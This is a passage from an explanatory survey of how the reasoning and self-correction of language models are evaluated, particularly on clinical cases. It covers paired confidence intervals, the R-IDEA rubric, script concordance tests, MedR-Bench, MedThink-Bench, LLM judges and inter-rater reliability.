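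A grading error distorts a comparison less if it affects the first and revised answers equally. On MATH, the grading program used by Chen, Qu and Wang rejected right answers in about 28% of the readable cases because of how the models had written them. These errors affected both sets of answers equally, so the content part didn't change when a computer-algebra program regraded the answers.

### Repeated runs and paired intervals

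The first and revised answers concern the same questions, so an assessor should analyse them in pairs. In the example with 1,000 questions, 80 answers became right and 35 became wrong. The 95% interval for the gain is

4.5 ± 1.96 × √(80 + 35 − 45²/1,000) / 10 = 4.5 ± 2.1 points

If accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.5% and the assessor treated the two scores as separate samples, the interval would be ±3.9 points, nearly twice as wide as the paired interval. Pairing removes the uncertainty about whether one sample happened to contain easier questions.

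The paired interval, 2.4 to 6.6 points, excludes zero, but the interval for the content part is −0.5 ± 1.3 points, which doesn't show a change in either direction. A statistically significant gain can therefore come entirely from formatting.

Running each question several times reduces the noise from a model's varying answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 500 questions. A paired comparison with one answer per question had a z-score of 1.7, just below the usual threshold of about 2. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive stages of training raised the z-score to a convincing 3.5.

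Repeated runs don't add new questions, though. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) tests the effect of treating five runs on each of 99 programming problems as 495 independent results. For conclusions about new problems, the pooled interval was about half as wide as the correct one, which came from resampling the problems first and then the runs within each problem. For conclusions about those 99 problems only, the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been. Researchers therefore have to state which conclusion their interval supports.

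Testing many methods also produces chance findings. With 36 comparisons and a 5% threshold, about two would look significant even if no method differed from the baseline. Of Mirzaei's ten reliably worse results, only two remained significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons.

### The Kamoi checklist

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement over self-correction arises because studies answer one of three questions without saying which. They give requirements for each question, condensed here.

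| What the study claims | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Any positive result | State the question and the type of self-correction. Don't use an answer key. Report the data and computing cost of any fine-tuning. |
| 1. A model can improve its best first answers unaided | Use a strong first prompt and intrinsic self-correction only. |
| 2. A model can improve its best first answers with outside information | Use a strong first prompt. As far as possible, use the same tools, knowledge and fine-tuning for the first answer too. |
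| 3. The final answers are better than those of other methods | Compare with strong alternatives at a similar computing cost. |
| Self-correction fails | State which claim the result refutes. Use strong review prompts. Disclose if the test left out tools that would be available in practice. |

They also recommend measuring feedback quality directly, for example by how accurately the feedback detects errors. The 2024 checklist doesn't cover unreadable answers, token limits or confidence intervals, so an assessor has to add those.

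The second and third claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a system searches the web only when it revises. Its final answers may be better than those of other systems, which would support the third claim. But it could have searched before its first answer too, so the improvement from its first answer to its final one doesn't support the second claim.

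## Rating the reasoning of models on clinical cases

Medical researchers grade a model's reasoning as well as its diagnosis, because doctors have to act before they know whether the diagnosis is right. Doctors rely on the reasoning to decide which tests to order, which dangerous conditions to rule out first and what to do if the treatment fails. A model can also name the right disease but recommend the wrong next step. Sim and Chen (2025) add in *Critique of impure reason* that a doctor who disagrees with a model can find the source of the disagreement only by seeing how the model reached its conclusion.

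Medical schools already rated the clinical reasoning of trainees, so researchers could borrow their instruments. Some are rubrics for the notes that doctors write about a patient. Others have trainees judge how a new finding changes a suspected diagnosis. One checklist described in *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability* covers 24 reasoning tasks, and students earn a point each time they perform one, including repeats. That may work for students with limited time, but a model that writes at length could gain points by repeating itself. Researchers therefore need to check that an instrument that works for people also works for models before they use it.

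### The R-IDEA rubric

Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA) is a 10-point rubric for the assessment section of a hospital admission note. Schaye, Miller and colleagues published it in 2021, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, for giving feedback to residents (doctors in specialist training) and fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty).

| Domain | Points | How the rater awards them |
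|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0 to 4 | One each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and precise medical terms or unifying concepts |
| Differential diagnosis (the list of possible diagnoses) | 0 to 2 | One if the list or its ranking is only implied, or if it names just a category such as "cardiac"; two if both are explicit |
| Explanation of the lead diagnosis | 0 to 2 | One for one objective finding, two for two or more |
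| Explanation of an alternative diagnosis | 0 to 2 | One for one objective finding, two for two or more |

A score of 6 or more counts as high quality. Four physicians set this threshold by combining the failure rates and the lowest and highest cut-offs they would accept.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman became breathless this morning, five days after a knee replacement. Her right calf is swollen, her heart rate is 115 and her oxygen level is low. Her temperature and blood pressure are normal, and her chest X-ray is clear. She has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Three models write notes that differ after the same opening summary: "58-year-old woman, five days after knee replacement, with acute breathlessness since this morning." The summary earns 4 points because it contains a risk factor, the complaint, the time course and a precise term ("acute").

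| Rest of the note | Summary | Differential | Lead | Alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most likely pulmonary embolism, given the swollen calf and fast heart rate. Pneumonia is less likely, since she has no fever and a clear X-ray." | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| "This is a pulmonary embolism." | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| "Most likely pneumonia, given the low oxygen and fast heart rate. Pulmonary embolism is less likely, since her blood pressure is normal and her X-ray is clear." | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

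The second note scores below the threshold even though it is right. A rater who counts findings would give the third note full marks, but it is wrong. It ignores the swollen calf, and a clear X-ray is a reason to doubt pneumonia. Schaye and colleagues didn't have the patients' full records, so they rated only whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. They intended supervisors to judge both.

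The trainees' 252 notes averaged 5.75 points, and 53% reached the threshold. They averaged 3.37 of the 4 points for the summary but only 0.49 of the 2 points for explaining an alternative diagnosis. Schaye and colleagues suspect that the trainees spent little time on alternatives rather than lacked the skill. Models seldom leave out an explanation to save time, so comparing doctors and models on this rubric partly measures how much each wrote.

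An early comparison showed that a model can demonstrate its reasoning well and still be wrong. GPT-4 had a median R-IDEA score of 10, compared with 9 for 21 attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) and 8 for 18 residents (HealthDay, 2024). But GPT-4 was also "just plain wrong" significantly more often, according to *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024), a report from the hospital behind the study.

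### Six experiments with o1

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues first described the best-known comparison of a reasoning model with doctors in a 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and the journal version appeared in *Science* in April 2026. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview in five experiments, and its successor o1 on emergency patients in a sixth. The emergency figures below come from the journal version, and the rest from the preprint.

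| Cases | Measure | o1-preview or o1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | Correct diagnosis somewhere in the list | 78.3% | None on the full set |
| 20 teaching cases, each in four stages | Perfect R-IDEA scores | 78 of 80 | GPT-4 47, attending physicians 28, residents 16 |
| 5 cases about managing a patient | Median rubric score | 86% | GPT-4 42%, doctors with GPT-4 41%, doctors without it 34% |
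| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Median rubric score | 97% | GPT-4 92%, doctors with GPT-4 76%, doctors without it 74% |
| 5 primary care cases | Estimated probability of disease before and after a test | Similar to GPT-4, better on one case | 553 practitioners |
| 76 emergency patients, on arrival | Exact or very close diagnosis in the list | 67% | Two attending physicians, 55% and 50% |

o1-preview received 78 perfect scores out of 80 on R-IDEA, so the rubric can hardly distinguish it from any better model. The rubric may also no longer measure what matters most. For the same teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the proportion of diagnoses a doctor must not miss that appeared in the first list. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or either group of doctors. Its large lead on the rubric came mostly from writing complete explanations.

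In the R-IDEA experiment, the two raters graded only o1-preview's responses, while the scores for GPT-4 and the doctors came from an earlier study, so some of the difference could come from the raters. The same applies to the cases about managing a patient, and there the sample was only one model response to each of five cases. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd responding to the *Science* paper, argues that the large gap on these cases can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better than the doctors. Any rubric that gives points for each relevant item also favours longer lists, and a model will write longer lists than a doctor taking part in a study has the patience for.

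The journal's case reports may have been in o1-preview's training data. Brodeur and colleagues found that the model was correct on 79.8% of cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% of those from after, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. These percentages imply that only 34 cases came from after the cutoff, so the comparison could easily have missed a gap of 15 points. The six diagnostic cases are less likely to have been in the training data because they have never been public, but o1-preview's lead over the doctors on those cases wasn't statistically significant.

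### The emergency patients

The emergency experiment used randomly selected patients who came to a Boston hospital and were then admitted. At each of three stages (arrival, examination by an emergency doctor, and admission), o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians received the text of the record so far and listed possible diagnoses. Software reduced every answer to a ranked list of at most five diseases and spelled out abbreviations, so that style wouldn't reveal the source. Two other physicians, who had established the true diagnoses from the full records, scored the lists from 0 to 5. They mostly answered "can't tell" when asked whether a list came from a person or a model.

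This is the best-controlled of the six experiments, but the graders saw no reasoning. It measures only the outcome, and does so loosely, since a disease can appear in a list of five with little support from the evidence. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* makes the same criticism of scores based on such lists.

When patients arrived, o1 was right about roughly nine more of them than the better of the two physicians. If the two results came from separate samples of 76 patients, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points, more than the 12-point gap. A paired analysis could give a narrower margin. The gap shrank as more information became available. In the preprint, which had 79 patients, o1 was right in 79.7% of cases at admission and the better physician in 75.9%, a difference of three patients.

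Several experts commented on the paper in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong, so its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients or those with unusual symptoms. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London praised the evaluation but objected that the model saw only text, not images, heart tracings or the patient. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said the study shows that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data,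 but that this doesn't mean using them will improve care.

Both o1 models date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher, but their results on other tests are still uneven. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a comparison of several models on 29 short cases. The models were strong at the final diagnosis but persistently weak at producing and maintaining a broad list of alternatives. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, developed a standardised score of clinical competency called PrIME-LLM. Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored highest, at 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 64%.

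### The script concordance test

R-IDEA rewards a doctor for committing to a diagnosis and defending it. The script concordance test measures how much a new finding changes the doctor's mind, in cases where experts themselves may disagree. The "scripts" are the networks of knowledge about each illness that, in one theory of expertise, doctors apply to a patient. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe how to build one. Each question has three parts, which for the breathless patient could be:

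1. If you were thinking of pneumonia,
2. and you then found that the chest X-ray was clear,
3. pneumonia would become very unlikely (−2), unlikely (−1), neither more nor less likely (0), likely (+1) or very likely (+2).

There is no answer key in the usual sense. A panel of experienced doctors takes the test individually, and each answer earns credit according to how many of them chose it:

credit = panel members who chose this answer / panel members who chose the most common answer

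Suppose that of 15 panel members, eight choose −1, five choose −2 and two choose 0. The answer −1 earns 1 point, −2 earns 5/8 (0.63) and 0 earns 2/8 (0.25). Both positive answers earn nothing. The panel members would average 0.78 on this question, so a score of 100% represents someone who always agrees with the largest group rather than a typical expert.

Some disagreement among the experts makes a question in this test better at separating experienced from inexperienced doctors, whereas it would be a flaw in an ordinary multiple-choice question. Very wide disagreement is only noise. Fournier and colleagues recommend about 15 panel members for important examinations and report little benefit beyond 20. They acknowledge that the best way to score the test is still under debate. One weakness is that a candidate loses points for being right where most of the panel is wrong. The Clinical Data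 Interpretation test, a 72-question variant, avoids this by fixing one correct answer per question, but it gives no credit for a defensible minority view.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* introduced a public set of 750 such questions from 10 international datasets. McCoy and colleagues published the work in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* reports that the models did better than medical students but worse than residents and attending physicians. The models included versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes their poor results to overconfidence. McCoy told ICT&health that advanced models often misjudged uncertainty, gave too much weight to trivial details and failed to update their conclusions. Some of the tuning meant to make models more helpful had made the overconfidence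 worse.

These results appear to contradict the R-IDEA results because the two instruments reward different habits. A confident, fully argued note earns 10 points on R-IDEA whether or not the confidence is justified. On the script concordance test, a model that answers −2 whenever most doctors answer −1 loses points on every such question, even though its answers are in the right direction. A low score can therefore mean that a model misinterprets the evidence or only that it overestimates the evidence's effect. An assessor could distinguish these cases by also reporting how often the model's answer was in the same direction as the panel's most common answer.

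### MedR-Bench

Both kinds of test need doctors' time, which is limited, so researchers have tried to automate the grading. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built MedR-Bench from 1,453 case reports, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment. They used only reports published after July 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. GPT-4o reorganised each report into a summary of the patient, the reasoning from the report's discussion, and the diagnosis or treatment.

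A program called the Reasoning Evaluator, which is itself based on a language model, then grades a model's reasoning in four stages. It splits the text into steps. It separates effective steps, which add something new, from those that repeat earlier ones. It searches online medical sources to check whether each effective step is factually correct. Finally, it checks which steps from the case report appear in the model's reasoning. This produces three scores:

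efficiency = effective steps / all steps

factuality = correct effective steps / effective steps

completeness = steps from the case report that the model included / steps in the case report

Suppose a model writes ten reasoning steps. Eight are effective, so its efficiency is 80%. Seven of those eight are correct, so its factuality is 88%. The model covers three of the five steps in the case report, so its completeness is 60%.

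Qiu and colleagues tested five reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. When recommending examinations, most models scored close to 95% on factuality. On this task, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest efficiency, at 98.6%, and QwQ had the lowest, at 86.5%, perhaps because QwQ's training encouraged it to keep reflecting. Across the benchmark, the models made mostly correct statements but often left out critical steps.

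Even with a factuality of 95%, a long chain has a good chance of containing an error. A factually correct step can also be a poor inference. "Pneumonia can cause a fast heart rate" is true, but it doesn't justify choosing pneumonia as the diagnosis for the woman with the swollen calf. Factuality therefore covers only part of validity, one of the general criteria for steps.

Completeness depends on the case report, whose author wrote the discussion after learning the diagnosis. The discussion may leave out false leads that were reasonable at the time, and a model that reasons soundly by a different route loses points. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that reports omit some steps but treat the included steps as essential. The researchers couldn't calculate completeness for examinations at all, because reports rarely explain why a doctor ordered each test.

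The quality of the process can improve while the result gets worse, or the reverse. DeepSeek-R1 could first request examinations in only one round, then in any number of rounds.

| Information for DeepSeek-R1 | Share of the real examinations it requested | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| One round of requests | 43.6% | 71.8% |
| Unlimited rounds | 40.7% | 76.2% |
| All results supplied | Not applicable | 89.8% |

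With unlimited rounds, the model requested slightly fewer of the relevant examinations but made more correct diagnoses. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it benefited from going over the same results several times. They also saw models get stuck asking for examinations they had already received or that weren't available, a problem that can't appear in a test that supplies all the results.

### MedThink-Bench

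MedThink-Bench, introduced by Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, relies more heavily on experts. Ten medical experts chose 500 difficult questions from existing collections and agreed on step-by-step reasoning for each. A model answers the question and explains its reasoning. An LLM judge then compares the explanation with the experts' reasoning and scores it between 0 and 1. Experts also scored the explanations of all 12 models in the study, so the judge's scores could be checked against theirs.

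| Method | Lowest and highest average score among the 12 models | Correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.453 to 0.759 | |
| Judge with the experts' reasoning | 0.482 to 0.769 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Judge without it | 0.823 to 0.907 | 0.01 to 0.27 |

Without the experts' reasoning, the judge approved nearly everything, and its scores were almost unrelated to the experts'. When given that reasoning, it also ranked the twelve models much as the experts did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88. Assuming no ties, this means the judge and the experts ordered only four of the 66 pairs of models differently. Without the reasoning, tau was 0.06, or 31 pairs ordered differently, which is close to what chance would produce.

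The main judge, GPT-4o-mini, took 52 minutes and cost less than a dollar to complete an evaluation that took the experts 62 hours. But a judge can be too weak to use the reasoning it receives. When ten judges graded the same explanations by Llama-3.3-70B, the larger ones gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models gave averages between 0.70 and 0.89. Rewording the instructions made much less difference, with averages from 0.54 to 0.57.

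Most of the work in this method is writing out the experts' reasoning for every new question. A judge with a single reference may also mark down a correct argument that differs from it, as happens with reference solutions in mathematics. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, warn more generally that results on open-ended medical questions can change with the judge.

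A detailed rubric is an alternative to a reference, but it works better for some criteria than others. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 122 summaries by medical students, similar to the first part of an R-IDEA note. Each model graded every summary five times. Claude Sonnet 4 gave practically identical marks each time, but with the best instructions it matched the experts' marks only 71% of the time. Mistral Large matched them most often, at 77%. The models agreed with the experts more on yes-or-no criteria, such as factual accuracy, than on harder, three-level criteria, such as how well the student had narrowed down the diagnosis, which are closer to what "clinical reasoning" usually means.

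### Classifying the errors

A score doesn't show what went wrong. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces on 100 MedQA questions, which are in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The model answered 93 correctly, and a clinician on the team reviewed the seven errors.

| Question | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Newborn vomiting bile | Stuck with the textbook diagnosis although the timing didn't fit |
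| Respiratory failure | Took a change in the blood vessels for the cause of the disease |
| Blocked artery in a leg | Chose surgery and skipped the blood thinner that should come first |
| Porphyria, a disorder that causes blistering skin | Chose the second-choice treatment because one iron test was normal |
| Enzyme that processes glucose | Identified the enzyme but misremembered one of its properties |
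| Heart defect in a premature baby | Ruled out a drug too early and chose surgery |
| Flushing caused by a cholesterol drug | Replaced the drug instead of treating the side effect |

In several of these cases, the model identified the patient's condition correctly but got the next decision wrong, which a score for diagnosis alone would have missed. The list is a useful guide to what to look for, but seven errors are too few to estimate how common each type is. Even the overall error rate of 7% has a 95% interval from about 3% to 14%.

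Moëll and colleagues also found that answers with longer traces were more often wrong, and they suggest treating answers with traces under 5,000 characters as more reliable. Harder questions probably cause both long traces and errors, so a long trace may be a reasonable warning sign without being a reason to make models write less.

Some answers can be marked wrong because of flaws in the test question. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, ran o1 on all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set and traced the 63 it got wrong back to the website they came from. In 14 cases, MedQA had left out a figure from the original question that the model needed. In another 12, the website had since corrected an ambiguity. One of these questions described a three-month-old with a heart murmur, and the correct answer was a missing piece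 of a chromosome. The corrected version adds that the baby has muscle spasms when someone takes her blood pressure, which points to this answer rather than to alcohol during pregnancy.

That left 37 genuine errors. Removing the 26 faulty questions raises o1's accuracy from 95.0% to 97.0%. This correction is one-sided, though, because Liu and colleagues checked only the questions that o1 got wrong. Other questions may also be faulty, and o1 may have matched their expected answers by chance or memorization. No response from o1 or o3-mini mentioned that anything was missing from the faulty questions, while the later GPT-5.2's responses did so for a few. A doctor reasoning well would notice that the crucial image is missing, but MedQA gives no credit for this.

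Two reviewers sorted the 37 errors into four groups: combining information, choosing treatment, diagnosing, and basic principles. They based the groups on the errors themselves, working through five questions at a time and settling differences by discussion. Moëll and colleagues used the same collection without a similar check for faulty questions, so such questions could also explain some of DeepSeek-R1's seven errors.

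Percentages for different types of reasoning error are hard to interpret without the number of cases behind them. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed the explanations that models gave when they predicted whether patients would die or return to hospital. In 60 cases where models wrongly predicted a bad outcome, 28% of explanations contained invented or incorrect facts. When models wrongly predicted a good outcome, 100% of explanations had flawed logic. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of mistake have different causes, but the 100% figure comes from a single case.

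### How far clinicians agree

All of these methods depend on clinicians' judgement, either directly or through a reference. Zhu and colleagues had five clinicians rate explanations from 1 to 5 and used Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, to measure how much the clinicians agreed. The table shows the average rating, with kappa in brackets.

| Prediction | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
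|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, from measurements | 3.41 (0.79) | 4.14 (0.26) | 4.03 (0.57) |
| Readmission, from measurements | 3.60 (0.41) | 4.30 (0.67) | 4.05 (0.35) |
| Death in hospital, from discharge notes | 4.30 (0.59) | 4.60 (0.37) | 4.65 (0.43) |
| Readmission, from discharge notes | 2.80 (0.72) | 3.93 (0.55) | 3.13 (0.66) |

For the first prediction, the clinicians agreed well on whether an explanation was accurate and safe but poorly on whether its reasoning was good and complete. The high ratings in the third row also need some caution, because doctors write discharge notes after the outcome. The notes therefore contain hints about whether the patient died, which make a convincing explanation easier to write.

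Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, two physicians gave the same mark to 86% of o1-preview's plans for further tests, but kappa was only 0.28. Nearly all the plans received the top mark, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. This probably explains part of the 0.26 as well, since most of those ratings were high. For a strong model, kappa can fall simply because there are few bad answers for raters to agree on. An assessor should report the percentage agreement and the spread of the marks alongside kappa.

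Agreement can be poor even among specialists. Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, divided reasoning about kidney disease into nine steps, from summarising the patient to planning for a sudden deterioration. Four kidney specialists marked each step 0, 1 or 2 for four models on nine cases, without knowing which model had written it. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability that is 1 when raters' marks are fully consistent, was 0.36 for the average of the four. A standard formula, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

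reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If four raters together reach a reliability of 0.36, one rater alone reaches only about 0.12. Raising it to 0.80 would take almost 30 specialists. Here too, many marks were close to the maximum, which lowers the reliability. The study still gives stronger evidence that Llama 4 Maverick was clearly the weakest of the four models than that Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.57 on average) reasoned better than o3 (7.39).

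Unreliable marks also limit how well an automatic judge can appear to do. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the clinicians', its correlation with their marks can't exceed the square root of the marks' reliability. With a reliability of 0.36, even a perfect judge would correlate at only 0.60. By the same rule, the correlation of 0.87 that Zhou and colleagues report would require expert scores with a reliability of at least 0.76. A weak correlation can therefore mean that the judge is poor or the experts are inconsistent, and an assessor can't tell which unless several experts mark the same answers independently.

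Clear instructions for awarding points can greatly improve agreement between raters. When Schaye and colleagues used the original IDEA rubric, which didn't define its levels, the intraclass correlation was 0.55 on a first set of 15 notes. With the revised rubric, R-IDEA, it was 0.84 on 50 notes. Two physicians using R-IDEA on o1-preview's responses reached a kappa of 0.89. But raters agree on R-IDEA largely because they only have to count features of the text, which is why the wrong diagnosis of pneumonia can earn 10 points. It is harder for them to agree on whether that diagnosis follows from the evidence, which is what matters to the patient. If they scored this separately, with its own agreement figure, the more reliable scores wouldn't hide it.

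## Error detection and self-correction in medical tests

A model can write a well-argued diagnosis and score highly on a rubric such as R-IDEA without being able to tell when it is wrong. Medical researchers have tested models' ability to detect errors by having them revise their own answers and by having them check documents that doctors wrote.

### Up to ten rounds of reflection

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested intrinsic self-correction in GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They used 1,273 questions from US licensing exams (MedQA), 244 from Spanish specialist exams (HeadQA) and 500 about the findings of research abstracts (PubMedQA). The model first reasoned step by step and chose an answer. They then prompted it to check its reasoning for factual errors and logical flaws. If the model found no problems, it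 kept its answer. Otherwise it wrote new reasoning and a new answer, for up to ten rounds.

| Questions and model | First answer (%) | After reflection (%) | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, GPT-4o | 87.8 | 88.8 | +13 |
| MedQA, GPT-4o-mini | 74.8 | 76.0 | +15 |
| HeadQA, GPT-4o | 91.4 | 90.6 | −2 |
| HeadQA, GPT-4o-mini | 79.1 | 79.1 | 0 |
| PubMedQA, GPT-4o | 70.8 | 69.0 | −9 |
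| PubMedQA, GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 | 69.6 | −10 |

Accuracy usually levelled off after a few rounds, though GPT-4o-mini's went up and down on MedQA. GPT-4o accepted its first answer to more than 85% of the questions in each set, so later rounds could not change much.

Zhan and colleagues wanted to know how often reflection fixed, kept or introduced errors, but they published only net accuracy. GPT-4o initially got about 155 MedQA questions wrong. A net gain of 13 could mean that it fixed 13 errors and introduced none, for a recovery rate of 8% and a harm rate of zero. The gain would then be clearly larger than chance would produce. It could also mean that the model fixed 60 errors and introduced 47, for rates of 39% and 4%, in which case the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.6. The researchers recorded the answer at every round, so they could calculate both rates without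 a new experiment.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that when a model reflects, it often rationalises its first interpretation. They also suspect that reflection helps little on PubMedQA because the errors there come from misreading the evidence. Both explanations fit the results, but they scored only the models' answers, not the reasoning behind them. The two models date from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model.

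### Revising only the inadequate answers

Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1*, report larger improvements. They asked four models 59 questions about urology. Six urologists each scored every answer from 1 to 5, for a total of 6 to 30. The researchers considered totals below 10 inadequate and returned those answers to the same model with a short critique of their main weaknesses. Two weeks later, the same urologists scored the new answers without knowing whether they were original or revised.

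Scores rose by an average of 6.2 points for o3-mini with high reasoning effort, 5.2 for standard o3-mini, 4.7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.1 for DeepSeek-V3. The first three models' median revised answers were acceptable on the study's scale but well short of excellent. DeepSeek-V3's median revised answer was still inadequate, and its improvement wasn't statistically significant.

Because this design has models revise only their inadequate answers, it can show how often they repair bad answers but not how often they spoil good ones. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had 11 inadequate answers and 48 better ones. Suppose a clinic asked it to correct any errors in all 59, and it repaired eight of the 11 but spoiled eight of the 48. The clinic would still have 11 inadequate answers, but a study that revised only the original 11 would show a drop to three.

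In their critiques, the urologists also told the models what was wrong, so this wasn't intrinsic self-correction. Some of the increase may come from the scoring. An answer can fall just below 10 because the raters happened to be strict, and a second score for the same text would tend to be higher. Yan and colleagues don't report second scores for unchanged answers, which would have measured this effect.

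The published numbers also conflict. The median initial score for o3-mini's inadequate answers about guidelines is 5, but the lowest possible score is 6. Another table shows no guideline answer below 10 from any model, which would mean there were no inadequate answers to revise. The size of the improvements is therefore uncertain.

### Starting a model on a wrong line of thought

A doctor's first impression is often wrong, and a model that assists with diagnosis should be able to abandon one. In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, after separating questions that mainly require remembering a fact from those that require several steps of reasoning. They trained a small classifier to separate them and applied it to 11 biomedical question sets, where it labeled only 32.8% of the questions as mainly requiring reasoning. The classifier agreed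 with expert labels in 81% of cases, but a rule based only on question length reached 72%, so the "reasoning" label partly reflects length.

The researchers then began each response with a misleading sentence that proposed an incorrect option, expressed doubt and promised further thought. They averaged the results over three such openings. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the misleading opening.

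| Model | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 54.9 → 28.1 | 41.2 → 16.8 | 50.4 → 24.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 56.9 → 50.1 | 44.8 → 35.3 | 52.9 → 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 → 72.1 | 64.3 → 59.7 | 71.7 → 68.0 |
| o4-mini | 77.0 → 76.9 | 68.9 → 69.2 | 74.4 → 74.3 |

MedReason-8B, a small model trained on medical reasoning, lost more than half its accuracy and usually repeated the suggested answer. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, another small medical model, held up much better after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of an earlier version without that training fell from 51.9% to 32.6%.

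Thapa and colleagues conclude that the drop is especially large on reasoning questions. That is true of most of the models if the drop is measured as a share of the original accuracy. In percentage points, MedReason-8B lost slightly more on knowledge questions (26.8) than on reasoning questions (24.4). The result for o4-mini may not be fully comparable, because the model is closed and may have received the sentence as part of the question rather than as its own thought.

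Training can reduce the problem. When the researchers added misleading starts to a quarter of the training examples, a Llama-based model's relative drop in accuracy shrank from 19.3% to 4.9%, and its normal accuracy rose slightly. But the added starts were wrong in both training and testing, so the model may have learned to reject any opening guess, even a correct one.

### Familiar patterns and overconfidence

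A model can also make mistakes when a question resembles a common type. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a possible brain bleed, but was born without a brain. Another gives an implausible blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. About half of the questions included an option to seek more information.

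Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. The researchers designed the questions to make models fail, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary cases. The models are also from around the end of 2024. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians answered incorrectly, although the questions were supposed to be reasonable for a new medical graduate. The researchers inspected the questions that both the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 missed and found no systematic flaws.

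To measure confidence, they asked each question 15 times and calculated how consistent the answers were. They compared this with accuracy using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. If full agreement counts as a confidence of 1, a model that gives the same wrong answer all 15 times gets the worst possible score, 1. With a confidence of 0.6, a wrong answer would score 0.36. All the leading models were overconfident by this measure, and the smaller ones more so.

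Consistency is an imperfect measure of confidence, however. The researchers turned off random variation in the models' answers where they could, and between runs they changed only the patient's age, by up to ten days. A model with low confidence could therefore still repeat its answer, so the test may overestimate the models' overconfidence. The repetition is still a practical problem, because a doctor who asks the same model for a second opinion will probably get the same wrong answer.

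### Checking radiology reports

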